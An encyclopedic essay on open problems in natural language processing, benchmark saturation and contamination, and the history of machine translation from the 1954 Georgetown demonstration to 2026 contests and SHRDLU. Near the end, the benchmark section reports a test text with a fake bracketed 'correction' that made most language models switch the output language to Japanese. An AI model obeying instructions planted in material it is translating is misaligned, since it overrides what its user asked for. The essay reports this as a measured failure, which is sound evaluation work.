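# Unsolved problems in natural language processing and the claim that AI progress is different this time

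## What is claimed, what is doubted, and what would settle it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of building programs that analyse, translate, answer or produce human language. It dates from the 1940s. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have drawn most of the attention and money in NLP. A language model is a program trained to predict text, which people can then use to answer questions, translate or write. It counts as large when it has billions of adjustable numbers.

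Artificial intelligence (AI) has had booms like the present one before, when expectations and funding rose quickly, and AI winters after booms, when funding and interest fell. Many supporters of the present technology believe that this time is different. Sceptics point to obstacles, which are kinds of language task that they think present methods cannot master. Several of these obstacles are as old as the field.

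### From hand-written rules to reasoning models

The earliest programs worked from rules that people wrote by hand, such as dictionaries, grammars, and instructions for choosing between two senses of a word. Anyone could read such a program and see why it had gone wrong, but somebody had to foresee every case. Such rules dominated the field through much of the 1980s.

Statistics over text then displaced them. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 modelled English as a sequence in which each letter has some probability given the letters before it. Applied to words, the probability of a whole sentence is a product:

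P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". An n-gram model cuts the history down to the last few words and estimates each factor by counting. If "tea" follows 80 of the 1,000 occurrences of "strong" in a collection of text, the estimate for "tea" after "strong" is 0.08. The trouble is that most long sequences of words never occur in any collection, and a word twenty places back has no influence at all.

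Neural networks replace the table of counts with a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to make the word that actually came next more probable. Because the network represents similar words in similar ways, what it learns about tea carries over to coffee. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that can draw on every earlier word in a passage and trains efficiently on many processors at once. Linguistics contributed very little to it. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, was one of 19 NLP researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed for a 2025 oral history. She remembered one of the transformer's inventors almost teasing his audience about how arbitrary the design was and how well it worked.

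Today's large language models are transformers trained on next-word prediction, usually with further training to follow instructions. Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023) write in *Has It All Been Solved?* that the basic idea is still Shannon's, and that the changes were more text from the web and more computing power from graphics processors. Since 2024 developers have added reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

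### The sceptics' argument

The Conversation carried a plain version of the argument in February 2024. It starts in 1958, when the *New York Times* reported the US Navy's hopes for the Perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images into two categories: its successors would walk, talk and be conscious. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went on to promise a machine with average human intelligence by the mid to late 1970s. What arrived in 1974 was a winter. Programs of the time lacked the background knowledge that people use to resolve everyday ambiguities. Expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules in a narrow field, revived the business around 1980 and then failed on cases their rules did not cover, and a second winter began in 1987. ChatGPT, the article continues, still stumbles over idioms, metaphors and sarcasm. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

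1. Earlier booms ended when language proved harder than promised.
2. Comparable problems remain.
3. So this boom will end the same way.

Step 1 is only partly right historically. It fits machine translation well, where funding collapsed after a critical report to the US government in 1966. It fits the Perceptron and expert systems less well, since neither was mainly about language. Step 2 depends on the word "comparable". A program that could not interpret a sentence outside its toy world and a program that sometimes takes a sarcastic remark literally both have a problem with context, but that does not make the problems equally serious.

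Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if funding and use depend on the problems that remain, an assumption sceptics seldom state. The conclusion also needs a definition of "end". *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides a checkable one, defining an "NLP winter" as a fall of at least 50% from the peak in funding and job opportunities. Its survey of 327 active researchers ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. About 30% expected such a winter within ten years and 62% within thirty. The sample was small (about 5% of the people eligible) and heavily American. Respondents who expected a winter did not necessarily expect the technology to fail. Some suggested that NLP might dissolve into the rest of AI, in which case jobs under that name could halve while the work continued.

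### Three versions of "this time is different"

The claim that sceptics attack comes in at least three versions, and an obstacle that defeats one may leave another standing.

- The wide-use version: the technology will stay in wide use.
- The general-method version: one general method keeps improving across tasks.
- The human-level version: human-level AI will follow within years.

The historian Thomas Haigh accepts much of the wide-use version and rejects the human-level one. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that twentieth-century AI rarely left the laboratory, while large technology companies have deployed this century's AI across their platforms. But he thinks a technology that excels at faking intelligence is unlikely to be the right base for real intelligence. He also expects investors to lose money even if the technology delivers,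 as European investors did on American railways that went on to transform the country. A crash in share prices would therefore end the boom in one sense without refuting the wide-use version.

The general-method version can also fail on its own. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed at a conference that his statistical translation system kept improving as he trained it on more text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes established academics in the room panicking about their grants. Progress continued for about a decade, until neural translation overtook the statistical approach. People kept using Google Translate throughout, so the technology stayed in wide use even though the method behind it had reached its limits. This history is also awkward for the sceptic, because a better method replaced the old one and no AI winter followed.

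Anyone who argues, as the economist Robin Hanson does, that this time is not different needs to say which version he is denying.

### Three questions to put to an obstacle

A failure recorded in 2023 does not establish that the obstacle persists in the newest systems until somebody repeats the test on them. A good deal of sceptical writing relies on examples from models that their makers have since replaced.

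The general-method version of the claim gains support if a known weakness shrinks as general ability grows, rather than only when developers train for the test that exposed it. Improvement from such training shows that engineers can fix a weakness once someone has identified it, which has commercial value but gives little reason to expect success with the next one.

And does the claim in dispute depend on overcoming the obstacle at all? Sceptics and enthusiasts both tend to skip this one.

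Suppose a firm receives 1,000 letters a day and uses a program to draft the replies. The old release misreads 400 letters and the new one misreads 40, so the failure rate has dropped from 40% to 4%. A clerk needs five minutes to answer a letter unaided, one minute to check a draft, and five more to replace a bad one. Without the program, the letters take 5,000 minutes. With the old release, they take 3,000 minutes, of which 1,000 go to checking and 2,000 to replacing bad drafts. With the new release, they take 1,200 minutes, of which 1,000 go to checking and 200 to replacements. If the clerk catches every mistake, even the old release saves time, and the remaining 4% failure rate does not undermine the wide-use version of the claim.

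The drop in misread letters is not yet evidence for or against the general-method version of the claim. It would support that version if the new release also translates and summarises better, and nobody trained it specifically on letters. But if the developer trained it on the same letters the firm used in its test, and it misreads 38% of a fresh batch, then hardly anything has improved.

A program that errs on 4% of steps will complete a 50-step job correctly about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰), assuming that any single error spoils the result, errors are independent, and the program never corrects itself. Under the same assumptions, a person who errs on 0.5% of steps succeeds 78% of the time. A tenfold reduction in the error rate has taken the program from almost never succeeding to succeeding one time in eight, which is real progress but still far short of what the human-level version needs.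 A program that notices and repairs its own errors would do much better than these figures, so self-correction should be tested separately.

An average can also hide an obstacle. If 40 of the 1,000 letters are sarcastic and the new release misreads only those, it scores 96% but still fails on sarcasm every time.

### Benchmarks, saturation and contamination

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, that the top systems have become statistically indistinguishable, and measures it with an index. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the gap that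 chance alone would produce). It is 1 when the leaders tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On a test of 1,000 items with a best score of 96% and a fifth-best of 93%, R is about 0.52 and the index 0.76. Of the 60 text benchmarks examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high.

The count of 29 depends on a choice in the formula. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which the textbook formula uses. With all 1,000 items in the formula, the same two scores give an index below 0.001. Changing this setting hardly altered their ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that "nearly half are saturated".

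Saturation, where scores approach a test's ceiling, shows that systems have mastered a skill only if the test's items really measure it. If the items are few or shallow, the test has merely stopped separating good systems from better ones. In what is called stagnation, the leading systems bunch together well short of the ceiling. A lasting obstacle would produce that pattern, but so would a noisy test, and a new method may end the stagnation.

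Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training text. Exact copies are only part of it: *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the items, which a search for matching strings will miss. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of the size of the effect. The experimenters trained one small model in different ways and averaged its scores on six mathematics and science tests:

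| Training examples | Average score (%) | Score on the Minerva mathematics test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean | 42.47 | 34.01 |
| 13,735, including three copies of all six tests | 53.27 | 44.49 |
| 1.2 million clean | 61.18 | 37.50 |

The leak added almost 11 points, and a much larger amount of clean training added almost 19. A rising average could therefore come from either. On Minerva alone, the model that had seen the answers beat the one with far more clean training.

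The problem also affects publicly released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds, across 20 benchmarks, that some released base models, which have not yet had the instruction training most developers add, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. The models' ranking changes when leaked items earn no credit. The sceptical paper *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that not all high scores are spurious, but that contamination can rarely be ruled out. This makes high scores weaker evidence of ability, but it does not show that the models lack the ability.

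One remedy is to write new items after a model's training ends. Another is to use minimal pairs, which are two sentences with one small difference that changes the meaning or the right answer. In his column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh made six variants of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle in which a game-show contestant should switch doors to improve the odds of winning a car. He changed a few words in each variant so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT solved the original but recommended switching in all six variants, even when the host had already revealed the car. This is good evidence that ChatGPT at that time relied on the familiar wording. But Haigh's test predates the widespread use of reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether the weakness persists.

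### What researchers thought was left

In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for at least some important problems.

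GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had already shocked a few of their colleagues. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania told Quanta Magazine that he tried it on his former doctoral students' topics and found he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave it logic questions to show that it was only performing a party trick, but had to admit to his group that it was doing more than that. The shock became widespread with ChatGPT. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared "in a day".

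A problem can have "disappeared" from research because a program solved it, because only a rich company can afford to work on it, or because it went out of fashion. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that whole categories of research had become either no longer interesting or no longer practical for academics. Potts noted that researchers had stopped asking questions the field once thought central, such as whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative emotion. These recollections are good evidence that the change felt abrupt, but poor evidence of which problems were solved. The people interviewed also disagree. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, denied that language was "done", and the linguist Emily Bender called the turn to chatbots a dead end.

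In 2023, Ignat and colleagues at the University of Michigan responded to the feeling that nothing remained to work on by listing fourteen research areas and 45 directions that, in their judgement, large language models could not directly solve. For some areas they blamed the models' need for large amounts of data, or their weakness in reasoning and in grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. For others, such as sign language and gesture, the right data did not exist. They wrote that models often made obvious mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and they partly blamed next-word prediction, which can reward an invalid argument that sounds likely.

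The list is a biased guide to the obstacles of 2023, as its compilers acknowledge. They wanted topics that could fill a doctoral thesis on a university's budget, and they left out tasks that models already performed, but badly, such as summarization and question answering. The list may therefore include easy problems that industry had neglected and omit hard ones. Reasoning models are a later, direct attempt to solve one of its main problems.

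*Linguistics and Language Models*, by Rogers, Schneider and Webber, records the discussions of 40 scholars who met at Dagstuhl in Germany in July 2025. Mark Johnson of Macquarie University argued there that the models' command of language was already good enough for most practical tasks, and that research had reasonably turned to the content of what they write, namely reducing hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and getting models to follow instructions. Aurelie Herbelot disagreed on one point about language. She said that models with excellent benchmark scores still struggle with quantification, the use of words like "most" and "few", where the right answer depends on tracking exactly which individuals a sentence is about.

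## Machine translation from 1954 to 2026

Machine translation is the oldest task in natural language processing, and it has been through every AI boom. The work of professional translators is an obvious standard for judging it, and most of the disputes in its history are about how to make the comparison.

### A demonstration and a committee

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM invited reporters to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 printed the English within seconds. It translated *Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechyi* as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The demonstration included more than sixty sentences, many of them about chemistry.

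The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules, and it did not analyse the structure of whole sentences. Each dictionary entry carried number codes that selected the rule to apply. The simplest rule replaced a word with its one English equivalent. Another swapped two words, so that *general mayor* became "major general". Two more chose between English equivalents by checking the word before or the word after. The Russian *o*, for example, usually means "about" but becomes "of" after the word for "science". The remaining two dropped a word or added one.

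The Georgetown demonstration worked because the team had chosen the sentences and written the dictionary together. For a word with five meanings, the dictionary needed only the one or two used in those sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the group, nevertheless predicted that machine translation might be achieved in important fields for several languages within five years, perhaps three. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science and spent about $20 million on the research over roughly the next decade. By 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, was arguing that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible because it requires everyday knowledge, such as the relative sizes of a box and a playpen.

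In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy appointed the seven-member Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, and published its report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966. The committee first examined the demand for translation. It found no shortage of translators and suspected that the government was already commissioning translations that hardly anyone read. It also reported that scientists who regularly needed Russian papers could learn to read those in their own field in 200 hours or less.

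The committee judged translation quality partly from an experiment by one of its members, the psychologist John B. Carroll. Readers rated the intelligibility of single sentences from human and machine translations of Russian scientific text on a nine-point scale. To measure accuracy, Carroll showed readers the translation first, then the original or a careful English version of it, and asked them to rate how much they learned from the second text. Learning a lot meant that the translation was poor. The machine translations did worse on average on both measures. The committee wrote that people could mostly decipher raw machine output, but that it made "slow and painful reading" and that correcting it saved neither time nor money compared with translating from scratch.

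ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting quick practical returns, and fund aids for human translators, such as automatic dictionaries and better ways of measuring quality. It described early results on simple or selected text, such as those from 1954, as "deceptively encouraging". Most federal funding for translation research then stopped for more than a decade.

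This was an argument about the cost of translating Russian science for American officials, and it was sound for that market. ALPAC's editors had to rewrite nearly every draft. The committee said much less about places with different needs. Systran, a rule-based program with roots in the Georgetown work, went into service with the US Air Force in 1970, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. From 1977 Canada translated its weather bulletins into French with Météo, a program that could translate nothing else. Research declined in the winter that followed ALPAC, but a small amount of practical use continued and even grew.

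### Human parity in 2018

By 2018, neural networks had replaced both hand-written rules and tables of counts, and a group at Microsoft made a bolder claim than Dostert's. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a system's output and their scores for human translations of the same texts. The group used 2,001 news sentences from the 2017 edition of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main annual contest. Bilingual raters scored one sentence at a time from 0 to 100, and Microsoft's best systems met the definition.

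Within months, two other groups had challenged the result. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and human translations. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators chose the machine in 50% of comparisons and the human in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. With whole articles, they chose the human in 52% and the machine in 37%. They preferred the human version for fluency in both cases. Whole articles exposed inconsistencies between sentences. For example, the machine had given one service of the messaging app WeChat three different English names, one of which mentioned Twitter.

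Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different flaw. Half of the Chinese sentences were originally written in English, and the organisers had them translated into Chinese to build the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the language, so it is easier to translate back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine translations, and the gap was wider when professional translators did the rating.

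These two papers refuted the claim that machine translation had reached parity with human translation, but the improvement since 1966 was real. In 1966, the difference between a machine's sentence and a translator's was obvious without statistical analysis. By 2018, professionals who judged accuracy one sentence at a time had no reliable preference for the human translation.

### The 2025 contest

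WMT's organisers have put their view of the state of the art into the subtitles of their findings papers. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", where LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

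The 2025 contest compared 60 systems, of which 36 were entries and 24 were language models and online services whose translations the organisers collected themselves. Professional annotators judged the output for 15 of the 30 language pairs. For most of these pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Applying the lessons of 2018, the organisers had annotators judge passages of about 100 words within whole documents, and used only source texts that were not themselves translations. They also chose recent texts to guard against contamination: opinion pieces from February 2025, threads from the social network Mastodon, YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, and two chapters of an amateur story posted that April.

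To make the test harder, the organisers used a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how badly systems will translate it. They ran the model over a large pool of news, social media and speech, kept the documents with the worst predicted translations, and removed garbled ones by hand.

Even so, the human reference translation reached the top cluster for only six of the 15 language pairs. A cluster is a group of systems that the annotators' scores cannot reliably separate, so in the other nine pairs at least one machine ranked reliably above the human translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. Google built it as a general-purpose model, and its success at a task that once used specialized systems is good evidence for the general-method version of the claim.

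Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate and literature the easiest. For speech, the systems could work from automatic transcripts full of recognition errors, whereas the people who translated the Czech clips watched the videos and corrected the transcripts first. The literary text was two chapters of fan fiction, which is little evidence of how well the systems would translate a novelist such as Flaubert. Kocmi and colleagues also report that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

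The tally across 15 pairs combines translation from English into Chinese, which has enormous amounts of training text, with translation into Bhojpuri and Maasai, which have very little. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the spread, using the translations that annotators rated best in 2025 for seven better-resourced pairs. These averaged 98.9 out of 100 for English into Simplified Chinese, 88.9 for Estonian and 83.4 for Icelandic. Different people rated each language, and some groups are stricter than others, but strictness alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap among the best translations.

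### WMT26 and the disappearing reference

WMT (2026) planned 23 translation directions for the next contest. Annotators would see competing versions of a text side by side, and a system that did not follow an instruction (to use formal address, to keep to a glossary, to keep a file format valid) would lose marks for mistranslation. The organisers encouraged translators to write the references by correcting machine output (post-editing), and for many language pairs they would commission no reference at all.

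In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model ranked all the translations in the contest without seeing any reference. Post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3, better than any machine, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. Post-editing may produce more polished text, or an automatic grader may favour translations that follow the source closely, as post-edited ones do, and penalise translators who take liberties. The paper could not distinguish between these explanations without human judgements. Under either one, a system could beat one professional and lose to another on the same texts, so a claim that it beats human translation depends on which human translation it was compared with.

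Ten language pairs had no human reference translations, so Kanojia and colleagues tried to generate substitutes. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, automatic graders scored the candidates, and a program kept the best one for each document. Of these, 154 appeared to be in the wrong language, though nine were false alarms involving Indonesian. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Another 50 that should have been in Belarusian were in Ukrainian. The graders had given fluent text in a larger neighbouring language higher scores than translations into the correct one. Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed every case, but someone first had to check for the problem.

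In the human evaluation for WMT26, these composite translations matched the strongest entries wherever the program had chosen a leading model's output, but scored as much as 17 points lower where it had chosen another output. Annotators therefore saw large differences in quality that the automatic graders had missed. Similarly, in 2025 a system from the Hunyuan family came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges.

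The technology of 1954 still has some use for the smallest languages. Developers now aim to translate some 1,600 languages, yet the programme of *WMT26* lists an entry for Northern Sámi that Flammie Pirinen built from dictionaries and translation rules.

The newest models have only automatic grades, which need to be read with some care. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team tested several of these models on 20 of the WMT26 language pairs. The first grade below averages scores from two language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an older Qwen, and the second comes from an OpenAI model. Where there are two figures, the first is for the model answering directly and the second is for the same model reasoning first.

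| Model | Grade from DeepSeek and Qwen | Grade from OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.7 → 92.6 | 79.2 → 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 86.9 → 91.3 | 81.3 → 83.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 85.9 → 89.5 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |

DeepSeek's model ranks first, and Qwen's second, in a column that DeepSeek's model helped to grade. Favouritism probably doesn't fully explain this, since both also lead the other column, but all six models there are within about four points of each other. It would be rash to name a winner from these scores. Tencent tested ten models with and without reasoning, including the three in the table, and all ten translated better on both grades when they reasoned first. Developers introduced reasoning mainly to improve mathematics and programming, so a gain in translation is the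 kind of spillover that the general-method version predicts.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected texts on which leading systems fail, rather than a representative sample. By 1 September 2026, their Last Translation Benchmark held 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, supplied by 260 contributors, with more inputs to follow. Most are short texts, and a few are images, audio or video.

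A contributor enters a text and a correct translation, and the website shows translations from up to ten systems. After seeing where these go wrong, the contributor writes one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy, and a language model checks each translation against them. The text qualifies only if all but two of the ten systems break at least one rule and the contributor's translation satisfies them all. A second contributor who knows both languages then checks that the rules are fair and the errors matter. Contributors needed ten attempts on average to find a text that was hard enough.

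One of the texts is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", for translation into Czech. The English word "nurse" doesn't specify sex, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, is feminine (it also means "sister"), and the number and adjective in front of it have to agree with it. A translator must therefore infer from the men's record that the nurses are men, and avoid the usual word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote some version of *dvě nové sestry*, with feminine forms throughout, even though GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote *mužský*, "men's", before the word for "record". The contributor wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, which is masculine throughout.

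Under the rule, a translation must not use *sestra*, or any similar word that implies women, for "nurse". All three systems break the rule and score zero, although they translate the record, the distance and the number of people correctly. The human version passes with *zdravotník*, although this word is broader, closer to "health worker", and so also loses some of the meaning. A rule of this kind tests only one thing, but after reading it, a checker can recognise a problem they would never have spotted on their own.

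The table gives results on 911 of the texts for the human translations and eleven of the 29 models tested. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, did all the checking. The last column shows the grades it gave the same translations for general quality when it had not seen the rules.

| Translator | Passes every rule (%) | General quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 83.3 |
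| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2 | 80.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.7 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3 | 77.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 | 61.9 |

Gemini's 44% in the middle column is its pass rate on texts chosen because most systems failed them, not on translations in general. A text could enter the collection only if at most two of ten systems passed it, so the average pass rate of those ten at entry could not exceed 20%, however good they were. The 911 texts were selected from that collection, partly for extra difficulty. The human score is near 100 because a text could enter only if its human translation passed. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and say that it does not estimate the quality a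 typical user gets.

The models' ranking is more informative than their absolute scores. Contributors chose texts without seeing GPT-5.6 Luna's translations, and it still fails about four times in five, so the difficulties evidently carry over from one model to another. The scores date from the middle of 2026 and may already understate the best systems, because the 29 models do not include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

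The last column casts doubt on automatic grading. Gemma 4 ranked nine of the eleven models above the human contributor, including several that had failed more than 80% of the texts. To check whether the contributors were right and the grader wrong, Zouhar's team asked 22 people who knew the languages to score a sample of 317 texts. They gave the human translations 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.0 before seeing the rules, and 90.8 and 68.1 after. So people prefer the human translations, but not by much until someone points out the error. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they had overlooked the error or thought it less important than the contributor did.

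Another experiment gave the rules to the translating models. With no rules, the models in this test passed 7.2% of the texts on average. When they first had to write their own rules, they passed 12.9%, and with the contributors' rules, 89.8%. Some rules reveal the answer, for instance by stating that a *babka* in the text is a pastry. But many of the models clearly had the vocabulary and grammar they needed and failed to recognize when a sentence required them.

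Two linguists sorted part of the collection by type of difficulty, and a language model then labelled the rest. A text can have more than one label, and the most common are metaphor (1,086), references to a particular culture (986), words with several senses (948) and regional or historical varieties of a language (709). In a Korean dialogue, a shopkeeper calls an elderly customer *halmeoni*, literally "grandma", and most systems translate the word as if she were the shopkeeper's grandmother. The Italian for "How do you say *formaggio* in English?" became "How do you say cheese in English?", although *formaggio* should have stayed in Italian.

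Most of these failures would have been familiar to ALPAC, but one is new. A contributor added a test sentence containing a fake correction, in brackets, that changed the target language from French to Japanese. Most language models obeyed it and wrote Japanese, while Google Translate correctly translated the whole sentence into French. The stronger systems did worse here because they could follow instructions. The collection also includes novelty tasks, such as translating an English sentence without vowels into a German one without vowels, but failing at those hardly matters to any business.

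### Ranking above a human reference

The objections of 2018 no longer justify dismissing the finding that machines beat the reference in nine of 15 language pairs. The annotators in 2025 were professionals, they worked with documents, and the texts were originals. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that current systems surpass the human reference on accuracy, which used to be their weak point. The same study also shows how much results depend on the scoring method, since one way of collecting judgements sorted its eight systems into four groups, another into five and a third into eight.

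One difficulty is that the reference is what one translator delivered on one occasion, and it contains mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues reprint a passage from WMT26, apparently about a racehorse, in which the English speaker says "we'll never know where we would have ended up". The human translator wrote the Czech for "we never know", a small slip that none of the three machines made. The annotator gave the human 90% and GPT-5.6 Sol 100%. Those scores are fair for this passage, but they are little evidence of what a good translator can do with time to revise.

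Another difficulty is that human judges disagree about translation quality. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared professional annotators who had marked the same translations. Agreement between their scores was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, and they seldom agreed on which passages were free of errors. Agreement was worst on detailed error marking and in languages with few resources. Tencent's team had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points.

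With noise on that scale, a small test can easily show parity if parity means "no significant difference". Suppose a human translation really is three points better than the machine's, and a different annotator scores each version of each text once. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 22 points (15.6 × √2). Over 100 texts, the average difference is uncertain by about 2.2 points, so a three-point advantage is not significant and the result counts as parity. Over 1,000 texts, the uncertainty falls to 0.7 points and the same advantage is clearly significant.

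Random noise cannot explain why a machine would reliably rank above the reference, though. A bias shared by the annotators could, such as a preference for smooth, literal text or a tendency to miss certain errors. People scored 317 texts before and after reading the rules, and the results suggest that annotators do miss such errors, at least in sentences chosen for their difficulty. When a machine ranks higher on ordinary text, its translation is probably better than the commissioned reference much of the time.

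That is a remarkable change since 1966, and it is enough to support the wide-use version of the claim. It is not parity for someone who has to rely on an unchecked translation, because a system with a good average can still make occasional serious errors. Tencent tested its previous translation model on 5,000 samples of text from real use. By its own automatic count, 56% of the outputs contained at least one inaccuracy, and 21.2% omitted or added something. The new model cuts the rate of omissions and additions by 74%, to roughly 5.5%, or one text in eighteen. That rate is excellent for a draft that a bilingual editor will read anyway, but a patient reading a translated medicine leaflet cannot tell whether it contains one of these errors.

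## SHRDLU, the Fifth Generation project and Watson

After ALPAC's report, many researchers concluded that translation programs had failed because they had no knowledge of the subject of the text. In "delivered by the next visitor", for example, "by" introduces the messenger, but in "delivered by the next day" it introduces a deadline, and a program could not work out the difference from a dictionary and grammar alone. Later projects tried to supply the missing knowledge in different ways. Terry Winograd wrote it by hand for a tiny world, the Japanese government paid for machines that would reason quickly from stored facts, and IBM searched an enormous library of text.

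### SHRDLU's toy blocks

Winograd wrote SHRDLU as a doctoral student at MIT and submitted his dissertation in August 1970. The program controlled a simulated robot arm above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, all shown on a screen. A person typed orders, questions and facts in English, and SHRDLU moved the blocks and typed replies.

Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the workings in enough detail to follow one command, "pick up a big red block":

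1. SHRDLU looks up the words, and its grammar finds an order made up of a verb and the noun phrase "a big red block".
2. It turns the noun phrase into a small search program: find something that is a block, is red and is big. The search runs through a database of every object in the scene, and tries another object whenever a condition fails. Because the phrase begins with "a", any match will do. When the user typed "grasp the pyramid", SHRDLU replied that it didn't know which one, since there were three.
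3. The dictionary entry for "pick up" is also a program. For one object it means grasping the object and raising the hand, and for several it means putting them away in the box.
4. The red block has a green one on top of it. A procedure for clearing objects checks whether the block supports anything, gets rid of what it finds, and checks again. Getting rid of the green block creates smaller goals, such as finding a free space and moving the hand there.
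5. With the top clear, the hand grasps the red block and lifts it, and SHRDLU types "OK".

SHRDLU kept a record of these goals and used it to explain its actions. When the user asked why it had picked up a small pyramid, it answered that it had done so to get rid of the pyramid. Over four more such questions, it traced its goals back to the final answer, "because you asked me to".

The steps also overlapped, which was unusual at the time. In "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the grammar first grouped "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single object. SHRDLU immediately checked its database, found no blue pyramid on a block, and switched to the other reading, in which the block is in the box. Many sentences that are ambiguous on paper have only one sensible reading in a given situation, and SHRDLU could find it because it had a complete list of what existed.

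Winograd's plans went beyond moving blocks. He opened his MIT report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), by describing a future in which people could give orders to computers as they would to a librarian or a secretary. He wrote that "the language programs do not depend on any special subject matter" and that they already had other uses.

That was a fair description of the grammar, but the grammar was only part of SHRDLU. By Winograd's count, its grammar and general rules of meaning filled 22,500 units of computer memory. The dictionary and the knowledge of blocks filled another 16,500, for a vocabulary of 200 words and a world of little more than a table, a box and some toys. Somebody would have to rewrite the second part for every new subject. In *Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), Winograd called it folly, at that stage, to try to give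 a program everything a person brings to a conversation, which was why he had chosen such a small world.

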